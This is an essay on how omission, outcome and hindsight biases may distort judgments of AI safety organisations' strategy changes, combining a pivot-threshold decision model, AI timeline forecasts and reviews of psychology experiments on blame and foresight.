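# Omission bias and hindsight in judging changes of AI safety strategy

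## What makes a change of AI safety strategy too early or too late?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from doing harm on a very large scale. The people who fund and do this work have to choose projects without knowing when the most powerful systems will arrive. Founding a research field or training doctoral students takes five years or more to produce results, while briefing the officials now in office can produce results within months. The better use of money depends heavily on the arrival date. Estimates of that date keep changing, so organisations change course, and others then tell them they moved too early or too late.

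People may judge changes of strategy that came too early differently from those that came too late. A premature change leaves a record of closed projects and failed predictions, while the harm from a late one usually has to be inferred. To tell whether people treat the two errors alike, we first need to define each error and say when a careful decision-maker should risk it.

### Timelines and pivots

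Someone's *timelines* are their probability estimates for when AI with a specified, very high capability will arrive. The capability has to be specified because people have different ones in mind. Many mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), instead estimates when there will be AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median year is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval is three to a hundred years.

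A single year is a poor summary of such a wide range of possible dates. Ord's example is the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to reach the level of top human experts, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would do so by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a one in ten chance that it would take more than 25 years.

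Timelines also move in both directions. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the group's forecasters now thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before that update, the most bullish of the forecasters had given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

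A *pivot* is a deliberate shift of an organisation's or funder's money, staff or public position from one AI safety strategy to another. In April 2025, the careers charity 80,000 Hours focused its new work on AGI and almost stopped investigating careers unrelated to AI, as *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put policy and public communication above technical research in 2023, and gave its reasons in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). MIRI's founders had set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, but they made a sharper pivot around 2003, when they decided that the real problem was making such AI safe.

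Timelines are seldom the whole reason for a pivot. MIRI's researchers expected AGI fairly soon, with a median estimate of nine years in an autumn 2023 poll, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. But the MIRI update also cites a research push, begun in 2017, that had "largely failed", and a public and political class more receptive to warnings than MIRI had thought. One staff member dissented in the same document, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. That disagreement would remain unsettled even if AGI arrived exactly on MIRI's median date.

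A *premature pivot* is made for a development that then comes much later than planned for, or not at all. A *late pivot* is made after the time when it would have done the most good, or never made at all. The second definition is harder to apply because that time may pass well before anything dramatic happens. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that what matters is the "point of no return", when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. In one of his examples, AI is already embedded in the economy and earns so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. A campaign for a slowdown that might have worked some years earlier can no longer succeed, even though no AI has seized power.

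A commenter on the essay objected that no such date exists in itself, just as the point at which it is too late to stop a falling ball depends on how strong a net you have. The objection seems right, and Kokotajlo accepted most of it, replying that he had always meant the date to be relative to a particular group and its influence. Judging a pivot "too late" therefore requires specifying which organisation is pivoting and what means it would use. In the same month, it can be far too late to pivot to basic research but still early enough to pivot to emergency policy work.

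### The four cases and the pivot threshold

In a simple model, an organisation can either change its strategy or keep it, and AI timelines can turn out to be short or long. The loss from a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for those timelines, so the best choice has a loss of zero.

| | Timelines turn out short | Timelines turn out long |
|---|---|---|
| **Pivot** | Timely pivot: cost 0 | Premature pivot: cost *E* |
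| **Stay** | Late pivot, or none: cost *L* | Strategy rightly kept: cost 0 |

For 80,000 Hours, *E* would include the careers advice it did not produce on other problems, and *L* would include the people it would have failed to steer into AI safety work while they could still make a difference.

Let *p* be the probability of short timelines. Pivoting costs something only if timelines are long, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*E*. Staying costs something only if they are short, so its expected cost is *pL*. Pivoting is therefore the better choice when

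*pL* > (1 − *p*)*E*, which rearranges to *p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the *pivot threshold*, the probability of short timelines above which pivoting has the lower expected loss. It depends only on the ratio of *L* to *E*. The threshold is one half if they are equal and falls towards zero as *L* grows relative to *E*.

If *E* = 10, *L* = 100 and *p* = 0.2, the threshold is 10/110, or about 0.09, and *p* is more than twice that. The expected loss is 0.8 × 10 = 8 from pivoting and 0.2 × 100 = 20 from staying. The organisation should therefore pivot, even though there is an 80% chance that timelines will turn out long and the pivot will look premature.

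Someone who makes many such bets on unrelated matters can defend them by their average result. A hundred of them would produce about eighty apparent blunders and a total loss of 800, compared with 2,000 for staying put every time. AI safety organisations do not have that defence, because powerful AI arrives only once and they all face the same outcome. In the more likely case, all the organisations that changed strategy will look wrong.

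The numbers are illustrative, and changing them can change the answer. At *p* = 0.2, the two choices break even when *L* is four times *E*. If *L* falls from 100 to 30, the threshold for *p* rises to 0.25, and the organisation should stay because the expected loss is 6 from staying and 8 from pivoting.

Two of Ord's cases show how the same probability can support opposite choices when the stakes differ. A mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year cannot carry on as if it will not, because the town could be lost. Ord also puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20 per cent. A book needs roughly that long to have its effect, but he concludes that writing one can still be worthwhile because it keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. If transformative AI did arrive that soon, he would be "kicking"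 himself, but he would have lost some years of work.

The model leaves out the options of moving partially and of waiting to learn more. Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society shift some effort towards preparing for early arrival as a hedge, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on it. Waiting would be valuable if the evidence were going to settle the matter in time, but Ord thinks this very unlikely, and that by the time it did, only the bluntest responses would remain.

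### How large are the two costs?

Many people who favour acting on short timelines think that moving too early does less harm than moving too late. If powerful AI turns out to be decades away, those who rushed will have spent a few years on work that was less urgent than they thought, but some of that work will still be useful, and most of them can go back to what they were doing. If powerful AI arrives soon and nobody has prepared, there may be no second attempt. On this view, keeping the current strategy is also a bet on long timelines, even though nobody has to announce it.

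The reply is that being publicly wrong does damage that outlasts the project. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a physicist who writes as titotal (2025) objected to people basing life decisions on a model he considered shoddy. He advised plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and warned against actions that "could blow up in your face". Ord is far more sympathetic to the forecasters, but he worries that if a named year passes without incident, the public will write off the people who named it, or their whole community. He imagines a 2035 in which those working on catastrophic risk have lost much of their influence for this reason. This damage belongs in *E*, and it occurs in the world where AI is still to come and the field still needs people to listen.

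Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, replied to titotal that he mostly agreed about avoiding actions that backfire if timelines are long, but that nobody can pick a robust plan without at least a rough idea of how likely the various futures are. This problem seems hard to avoid. A plan that does tolerably well whether AI comes in two years or in forty may do little good in either case, and we can't decide whether to accept that trade-off without estimating probabilities.

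The reputational reply shows that *E* is larger than a few wasted years, but not that it comes close to *L*. With a one in five chance of short timelines, staying is the better choice only if *E* exceeds a quarter of *L*. But *L* is also easy to overstate, because it includes only the harm from an AI catastrophe that this organisation's pivot would have prevented, and that may be tiny. MIRI, for example, conceded in its update that its own policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", and defended them only as more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of.

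Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is the most careful attempt to estimate these stakes, though it is a rough research note in which Forethought expresses limited confidence. It separates the probability of each scenario from the "leverage" of acting in it, meaning how much good a given effort would do if that scenario happened. The usual case for focusing on short timelines is that fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of AI seizing control is higher. But longer timelines give the field time to grow and to understand the problem better. Forethought also estimates that a future in which humans keep control would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if AI research became fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because faster automation carries a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. An effort aimed at the 2027 scenario might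 therefore need to cut takeover risk by more than 1.5 percentage points to have greater leverage than one that cuts it by one point in the 2035 scenario.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policy specialists meet that bar, because they can start at once. Funders probably don't, since large sums take years to spend well. If so, the threshold is lower for a researcher than for a foundation, and the same forecast can justify a researcher in pivoting and a foundation in waiting. *E* also depends on the project. Forethought notes that research aimed at short timelines builds a community that can later turn to other problems, which reduces the loss from a premature pivot. But some work for long timelines, such as building up AI safety research in China, takes many years, and an organisation that drops it now cannot resume it later without loss.

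### Decision, outcome and blame

The question "Was the pivot a mistake?" combines three separate questions. Whether the *decision* was good depends on *p*, *E* and *L* as the decision-makers could reasonably have estimated them at the time. Whether the *outcome* was good depends on which of the four cases occurred. Who gets *blamed* depends on what other people notice and how they weigh it.

In the worked example, an organisation that pivots before timelines turn out to be long has made a good decision with a bad outcome. It can expect criticism, but calling its pivot "premature" describes only the outcome. A second organisation that faces the same odds and stakes but doesn't pivot has made a bad decision with a good outcome, and may well be praised for staying calm.

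80,000 Hours kept the first two questions apart when it announced its pivot. It called the move "taking a bet" that might not pay off, and defended it as right "ex ante and in expectation", that is, given the odds beforehand. Later events show how quickly the apparent outcome can change, even though what 80,000 Hours knew in April 2025 stayed the same. The announcement originally spoke of AGI by 2030. After January 2026 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade", because it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. A critic could then have called the pivot hasty. Nine months later Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back at the case for AGI by 2030 that he had published in March 2025. Many readers had accused him of believing the hype of AI company leaders, but he found that he had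 underestimated the pace of progress.

Three known biases could distort the answers:

- *Omission bias* is judging harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting.
- *Outcome bias* is rating the quality of a decision by how it turned out, with what the decider knew held fixed.
- *Hindsight bias* is overestimating, once the outcome is known, how foreseeable it was.

These biases need not all push judgments the same way. Omission bias would lead people to judge a premature pivot more harshly than an overdue one, and a leader who expects this may privately require a probability higher than *E* / (*E* + *L*) before changing strategy. Outcome bias counts against whoever was unlucky. Hindsight bias can hurt either side. If AI arrives early, the warning signs will seem to have been obvious for years, and an organisation that waited will look negligent. An organisation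 that pivoted will look credulous if AI arrives late, because the reasons for doubt will then seem to have been obvious all along.

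## Do people blame harmful action more than harmful inaction?

Much of the research on omission bias grew out of a question about vaccines. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children, and a vaccine that prevented the flu but could have fatal side effects. Participants marked the death rates among vaccinated children, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, at which they would vaccinate their own one-year-old. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10. The highest rate participants accepted was about 5.5 on average, and it was much the same when they were asked about supporting a law that required vaccination.

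In one variation, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so some vaccinated children still died of flu. Participants tolerated about 7 deaths in 10,000, although a death from flu is no better for the child than a death from the vaccine. In another, participants learned that some children were especially vulnerable to the side effects and that no test could identify them. The overall risk was unchanged, but the tolerated rate fell to 4.35 in 10,000. An equally unidentifiable group that was vulnerable to the flu made no such difference. Participants seem to have treated the gap in their knowledge only as a reason not to vaccinate.

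*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) examined how people judge others. In one story, given to 57 students, a club tennis player named John is about to play a famous professional, Ivan Lendl, and knows that Ivan is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Ivan falls ill and John wins either way, but 65 per cent of the students rated the silence as less immoral than the recommendation, and only one student did the reverse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet, and an innocent driver pays the fine. This time, 68 per cent rated keeping quiet as less immoral than lying. Students who rated the act and the omission differently placed them about 28 points apart, on average, on a 100-point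 scale.

John and the witness both want someone to come to harm, which is hardly true of an organisation that changes strategy at the wrong time. Another of the 1991 experiments is closer to that situation. An infection carried a 20 per cent risk of brain damage, and a treatment would remove that risk but had a 15 per cent risk of its own. The 48 participants rated both options as a doctor, as a patient and as a public health official deciding for many patients. In 13 per cent of cases they preferred to do nothing, although that was more dangerous. When Spranca and colleagues swapped the two risks, participants preferred the more dangerous treatment only 2 per cent of the time. One participant granted that treatment was slightly safer but added that "the blame would be yours" if it went wrong. The bias was no weaker for the official than for the doctor. Most answers still favoured the safer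 option, and the evidence for bias is that participants wrongly preferred inaction more often than they wrongly preferred treatment.

### How large is the gap?

Critics of these early experiments pointed out that each participant saw the act and the omission side by side, which may have prompted them to look for a difference. In ordinary life, people usually hear about one decision at a time. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending of each story. The researchers registered their predictions and methods before collecting the data. Participants again judged the harmful acts more immoral than the omissions, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. They also awarded the victim more compensation when the harm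 came from an act.

Showing each participant only one ending answers the criticism but creates a new problem. Spranca and colleagues had shown the endings together so that participants could see that John's intention was the same in each. Jamison and colleagues found that people who read a single ending thought the harm was more intentional when it came from an act. Some of the extra blame for the act may therefore have come from a reasonable guess about intention.

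Yeung, Yay and Feldman combined the available experiments in a meta-analysis. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, a poster presenting an early version, reported an overall effect of 0.80 standard deviations. The final 2022 analysis covered 49 effects from 21 samples and gave an estimate of 0.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results over null ones, were mixed, but the effect remained after most corrections.

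An effect of 0.45 is moderate. Suppose we pick one person who judged a harmful act and another who judged the matching omission. If their ratings follow bell curves of equal width, the first person will be the harsher judge about 62 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The figure is 54 at the bottom of the confidence interval and 71 at the top. Results also varied greatly between experiments. In the poster version, differences between the studies accounted for about 94 per cent of the variation in results, and some studies found no effect or the opposite one. The average of 0.45 is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to any particular kind of decision.

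The effect extends well beyond tennis. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* reports that people rated omissions as less wrong than acts for eleven of twelve kinds of offence, and that the difference was marginal for the twelfth, marijuana use. But the effect can disappear when people make their own choices for real money. The paid experiment in *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* found no omission effect in participants' own choices, though it left open whether they would have judged other people's choices differently.

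In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) tested how people judge others when money is at stake. In their game, players with a red button could gain 40 units by pressing it, but this cost a victim 120. Players with a green button could pay 40 units to undo the harm. A bystander then proposed fines, which took effect if the victim agreed. The bystander and the victim shared the cost of imposing them.

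In one version, harm required two people to press red and a single person to refuse to press green. Fining that one person would have protected the group more cheaply than fining two, but 32 of 37 groups proposed heavier fines, on average, for the harmful acts. The preference for punishing acts appeared across four experiments with 580 people in total. Handfield and colleagues did not expect so many people to punish omissions as well. In the main experiment, 78 per cent of those who proposed any fine proposed one for an omitter at least once.

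### Four explanations

Many participants explain their ratings by saying that an omission did not really cause the harm. Of 26 students who showed the bias in the original tennis story and gave clear answers about causes, 22 said that John had a larger causal role when he recommended the dressing and that this justified their ratings. When he kept silent, Ivan's own order was another obvious cause. Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, concluded that the bias depends largely on whether someone causes harm directly or indirectly, and much less on whether they act.

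If this is right, a late pivot should attract relatively little blame even when a great deal of harm follows. The obvious direct causes of an AI catastrophe would be the system and the company that built it, while a foundation that could have paid for precautions would be a much more distant cause. But when a foundation closes a research programme, it is clearly the direct cause of the closure.

A second explanation is that people read worse intentions into acts than into omissions. This explains some of the gap in the replication, but not all of it. In a follow-up to the tennis story, 33 students agreed that John had the same intention in both endings, but 10 of them still thought the recommendation was worse, and none thought the silence was worse. Intention should also matter less for pivots, because few people think a funder who moves too early or too late meant to do harm.

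Spranca and colleagues also checked whether people give extra credit for good acts. In their scenario, a railway mechanic can switch a runaway train from one track to another. Of 32 participants, 21 thought it worse to switch the train towards three workers than to let it roll towards three, and none thought the reverse. When the train ended up heading for two workers instead of three, ten ranked the switch above inaction and nine ranked it below. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a leader who changes strategy faces extra blame for a bad outcome but cannot count on extra praise for a good one.

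The third explanation is based on what people regard as normal. We find it easier to imagine not having done something than to imagine having done one of the many things we never did, so a harmful act stands out because the alternative is obvious. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, argue that this idea links a family of findings, including people's liking for default options. On their account, inaction attracts less blame than action only where people expect inaction, and it attracts more where they expect action. Baron and Ritov found a preference for whatever was normal, but it was small and could not explain the omission bias in their data.

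Finally, people may simply prefer to keep things as they are. Most experiments cannot distinguish this from a preference for inaction, because doing nothing usually changes nothing. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated the two using imaginary investors. Henry's manager proposes to switch his shares, and Henry keeps them by objecting. Frank receives a similar proposal and ends up with new shares because he does not object. Each later learns that he would have been $1,200 better off with the other shares. Participants thought that Henry would feel worse than Frank, even though Henry had kept his original shares.

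In a second experiment, with 50 people, Ritov and Baron varied which option was the status quo and which required action. When participants changed their choice depending on which option required action, they favoured inaction 72 per cent of the time. When they changed it depending on which option was the status quo, they favoured the status quo 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. However, *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reported later experiments that did find a separate bias towards the status quo. It seems safest to treat the two biases as different tendencies that usually favour the same choice.

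### When people hold inaction to be worse

Some people have the opposite bias, an *action bias*, and tolerate harm from action more than harm from inaction. Baron and Ritov (2004) found such people among their participants, but argued that omission bias would still be a concern if only a substantial minority showed it, because a minority can block a policy or lower the vaccination rate.

In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb challenged the original evidence more directly. They found that people leaned towards vaccinating, and objected that the earlier method made people trade off small probabilities when a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would have been easier. This criticism weakens the 5.5 in 10,000 figure as a measure of what parents would do. It applies less to the tennis and witness stories, which involve no probabilities.

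Earlier events can also reverse the usual pattern. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, told 165 Dutch students about two football coaches. One fields three new players for the next match, the other keeps his team unchanged, and both lose 3–0. If the students knew nothing about earlier matches, or knew that both teams had just won 4–0, most said that the coach who made changes would feel more regret. If both teams had just lost 4–0, which made it normal to try something else, most said that the coach who changed nothing would feel more regret.

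MIRI's position in 2023 resembles that of the losing coach. It had concluded that its earlier research push had largely failed, so a few more years of the same research would have been hard to justify if they had failed too. An organisation whose current work is going well doesn't have that excuse for changing, even if AI is advancing so fast that the work will soon be out of date. But the football study only showed that earlier failure changes how much regret people expect, and regret doesn't always go with blame. In the 2020 replication, participants blamed John and the witness more for acting but expected them to feel more regret for not acting. We therefore can't tell from the football study how much earlier failure changes whom people blame.

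How much more people blame harmful action than harmful inaction may also depend on the person's role. In three experiments, Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, varied the relationship between the person who did harm and the victim. The two might be friends or strangers, for example, or one might be the other's superior. People rated a lie as worse than deliberately withholding the truth, but the gap was smaller in roles that carried more responsibility, where people paid more attention to outcomes. Ritov and Baron (1990) mention earlier work in which people judging a decision-maker in a position of responsibility preferred action to inaction.

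Yeung and colleagues could not determine whether responsibility generally makes a difference. In their poster, its effect was not significant in one statistical model but was significant in another. In their finished analysis, they found some indication that role responsibility mattered, but only after adjusting for the small number of studies.

### Is the distinction a mistake?

Many philosophers deny that this pattern is an error, although the word "bias" suggests one. The psychologists who named it also think the distinction is usually sensible, because people who fail to prevent harm often do not know about it, while harmful acts tend to take more effort and worse motives. Handfield and colleagues add a practical reason. A rule against dropping litter on a beach is easier to enforce than a rule that everybody must collect it, because one person probably dropped the litter, while everyone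 who walked past could have picked it up. Omissions also leave less evidence, so it is harder to tell a culpable one from an innocent one. A community can therefore have good reason to blame acts more, even if an act and an omission would do the same harm.

Some philosophers go further and argue that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters in itself. On this view, each of us has a stronger claim not to be harmed by others than to be helped by them. If the two claims were equal, we would be as responsible for every death we could have prevented as for a killing, and morality would leave us hardly any room to live our own lives. Defenders usually support this view with examples, such as a dictator who threatens to shoot ten prisoners unless you shoot one of them. Most people think that you may refuse, and many think that you must.

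Spranca and colleagues reply that such cases usually differ in some other way. For example, giving in to the dictator would encourage more ultimatums. They also say that philosophers' intuitions cannot settle the matter, because the dispute is about whether those intuitions are reliable. A defender can answer that the opposing principle, that only consequences count, also needs support from intuition.

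Ritov and Baron (1990) have a better argument. Suppose you must either kill five people or let ten die, all picked at random from the same population. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act. A principle that forbids it puts your wish to avoid killing above their lives. The argument works because the same people face both risks. It is weaker for another of their examples, seeding hurricanes, which might reduce the total damage but would shift some of it to people who would otherwise have escaped.

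Pivots are partly like the vaccine and partly like the hurricane. If a funder moves money from one research programme to another in the hope of reducing the same danger, the public bears the risk whether the mistake is moving the money or leaving it where it was, so the distinction between acting and not acting seems to matter little. But a pivot also harms particular people, such as researchers who moved cities or turned down other jobs because the funder had promised them three years of support. The broken promise gives them reasonable grounds for complaint that a missed opportunity doesn't give the public. Extra blame is therefore easier to defend when a funder cancels grants halfway through than when it lets them finish and then funds something else. Neither case gives the funder a reason to discount the harm that waiting would cause.

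### Do pivots fit the pattern?

No participants in these studies judged a change of AI safety strategy, but we can use the model in the previous section to see what the bias would do if it carried over. Suppose a leader weighs harm done by acting *w* times as heavily as harm allowed by not acting. Pivoting then seems better to the leader only if *pL* > *w*(1 − *p*)*E*, which raises the threshold for *p* from *E* / (*E* + *L*) to *wE* / (*wE* + *L*).

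The average answer in the vaccination experiment, 5.5 deaths against 10, implies a *w* of about 1.8. With *E* = 10 and *L* = 100, this raises the threshold from about 0.09 to 0.15, so a leader who gives short timelines a 20 per cent chance would still pivot. If *L* is only 50, the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.26, and the same leader would not. On these numbers, the bias would change decisions only when they were already fairly close. It might still affect how people judge the leader afterwards, since the effect on blame is larger than the effect on decisions.

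Staying on course is less clearly an omission. Many funders make grants for a year or two and must then decide whether to renew them, so a funder that keeps supporting the same work acts each time it renews. Ritov and Baron (1992) thought that requiring action to keep an existing arrangement should make people favour it less. But in the conditions where both options required action, which are the most like a yearly renewal, participants favoured the existing option 62 per cent of the time. Having to decide may not be enough to stop people from treating renewal as the natural choice.

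Renewals can also reverse the usual roles of staying and changing. If a grant ends unless somebody renews it, the funder can leave an old strategy by letting its grants expire, but must sign to keep it. If it renewed them and the old strategy turned out badly, it would be in Henry's position, having acted to keep what it had. The renewal would also leave a dated document with somebody's name on it. Handfield and colleagues cite work by DeScioli and others in which people condemned omissions more when the omissions left a trace. But to complete a pivot, the funder must also choose and pay for new projects, and if those prove premature, they will count as its own doing.

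The evidence on social roles suggests that the gap in blame between harmful action and harmful inaction is smaller for organisations whose job is to act. Few people would blame a general education charity for having no plan for advanced AI. Inaction seems much worse from a foundation that exists to reduce the risk from advanced AI, because it has accepted responsibility for that problem. This is an extrapolation, because Haidt and Baron studied roles in personal relationships such as friendship, where the victim was a particular person. A foundation's potential victims are the whole public, most of whom have never heard of it.

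Responsibility can also increase blame for harmful action. According to Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), Haidt and Baron's participants thought a harmful act much more blameworthy when a superior did it than when an employee did. People may therefore judge a funder with a clear duty to act almost as severely for pivoting late as for pivoting too early, and more severely for either mistake than they would judge someone without that duty.

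## How does knowing the outcome change the verdict on a decision?

In the stories about the tennis player and the car accident, participants always knew that the harm had happened. People who judge a pivot also often know how things turned out, or think they do, but the leader had to decide without knowing.

Suppose a foundation changes strategy because it reasonably gives short AI timelines a 20 per cent chance, and AI then advances slowly. One critic shows hindsight bias by saying that anybody could have seen at the time that the chance was only 5 per cent. Another accepts the 20 per cent but shows outcome bias by still calling the change a bad decision because the rapid progress it was meant for never came.

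Hindsight bias can also produce a harsh verdict without outcome bias. With the costs used earlier (*E* = 10 and *L* = 100), the pivot threshold is about 9 per cent, so pivoting at 5 per cent would have been a mistake. A critic who wrongly remembers the odds as 5 per cent therefore reasons correctly, but from a false premise. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, diagrammed how an outcome can change the verdict either directly or by changing how probable the outcome seems to have been. They expected the two effects to combine in real life and distort judgments more than either would alone.

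### Was it foreseeable?

Baruch Fischhoff's classic 1975 experiments on hindsight bias are reprinted in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, which began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading the same account with an extra sentence reporting how the war had ended. Each of these groups was given a different ending.

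Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The estimated chance of a Gurka victory rose from 21 to 38 per cent among students who read that the Gurkas had won. Fischhoff also used accounts of a near-riot in Atlanta and of two patients in therapy. In all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome made it seem more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and its perceived odds roughly doubled.

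Some of this change could be sensible learning, as Fischhoff acknowledged. A British victory is slight evidence that the British were stronger than the account suggested. He therefore asked another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. This question leaves much less room for learning, because what people would have thought beforehand does not depend on what happened afterwards. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who did not know the ending. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the ending had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

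Knowing the outcome also changed how relevant the facts seemed. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who read that the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkas had won rated it 4.1.

People misremember their own forecasts in the same direction. In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the same people later tried to recall their predictions, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

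Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish this kind of false memory from the belief that an event had to happen and the belief that one could have seen it coming. These two beliefs matter more than false memory when we judge someone else's change of strategy. According to Roese and Vohs, the more easily people can explain the outcome, the stronger both beliefs become. A surprising outcome can even increase the bias if people find a way to explain it afterwards.

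Hindsight bias is modest on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. Both found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories, which pivots resemble more closely. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0 and 27 per cent of people, depending on the task and what they learn about the outcome.

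Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a combined effect of only 0.12. The bias probably exists, given how many other studies have found it, but the evidence doesn't support treating a doubling of the odds as a constant.

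### A flood, before and after

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied hindsight bias in judgments of negligence. In the study, 76 Stanford students watched a slide show with recorded testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge and flood the land upstream. The city could prevent this by paying an operator $100,000 a year to raise the bridge, and a flood would cost $1 million.

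Some students heard the testimony as members of a planning committee that had to decide whether to hire the operator. Others heard almost the same testimony as jurors, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups were to treat the operator as worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 per cent. The jurors were to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

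The 10 per cent rule is the pivot threshold, *E* / (*E* + *L*), applied to the flood decision. If the city hires the operator and no flood comes, it wastes $100,000, which is *E*. If it doesn't hire the operator and a flood comes, it loses $1 million instead of the $100,000 for an operator, so *L* is $900,000. The threshold is then $100,000 / $1 million, or 10 per cent.

Of the 25 committee members, 24 per cent would have hired the operator, but 57 per cent of the 51 jurors found that the city should have done so. The judge had warned half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made almost no difference to their verdicts.

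Jurors also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, as we would expect if hindsight bias had led them to blame the city. But students who reached the same verdict gave similar estimates whether or not they knew about the flood. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that some jurors may have decided on blame first and then chosen an estimate above or below 10 per cent to match. A trial may also make people more inclined to blame than a committee meeting does.

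Hastie and colleagues found a similar gap in 1999 with a story about a railway that authorities had ordered to stop running trains. According to The Jury Expert, a magazine about trials, 33 per cent of participants judging beforehand thought the railway should not be allowed to operate. Among those who learned that it had kept running and that a train had crashed and spilled toxins, 67 per cent called it negligent. In both studies, hindsight led people to judge somebody more harshly for keeping things as they were. A community with a strong omission bias could therefore still judge a late change of strategy harshly once the harm was clear.

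### Was it a bad decision?

To separate outcome bias from hindsight bias, Baron and Hershey told participants the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Students rated this decision from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite choice would have been inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

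Only 20 students took part in this experiment, but each rated 15 medical cases. On average, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher when they turned out well than when the same decisions turned out badly. They rated the version with the good outcome higher in 44 per cent of the matched pairs and the version with the bad outcome higher in 9 per cent. They rated the two versions equally in the rest, often because they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

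Afterwards, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had shown a clear bias. Four of the eight were confident that they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

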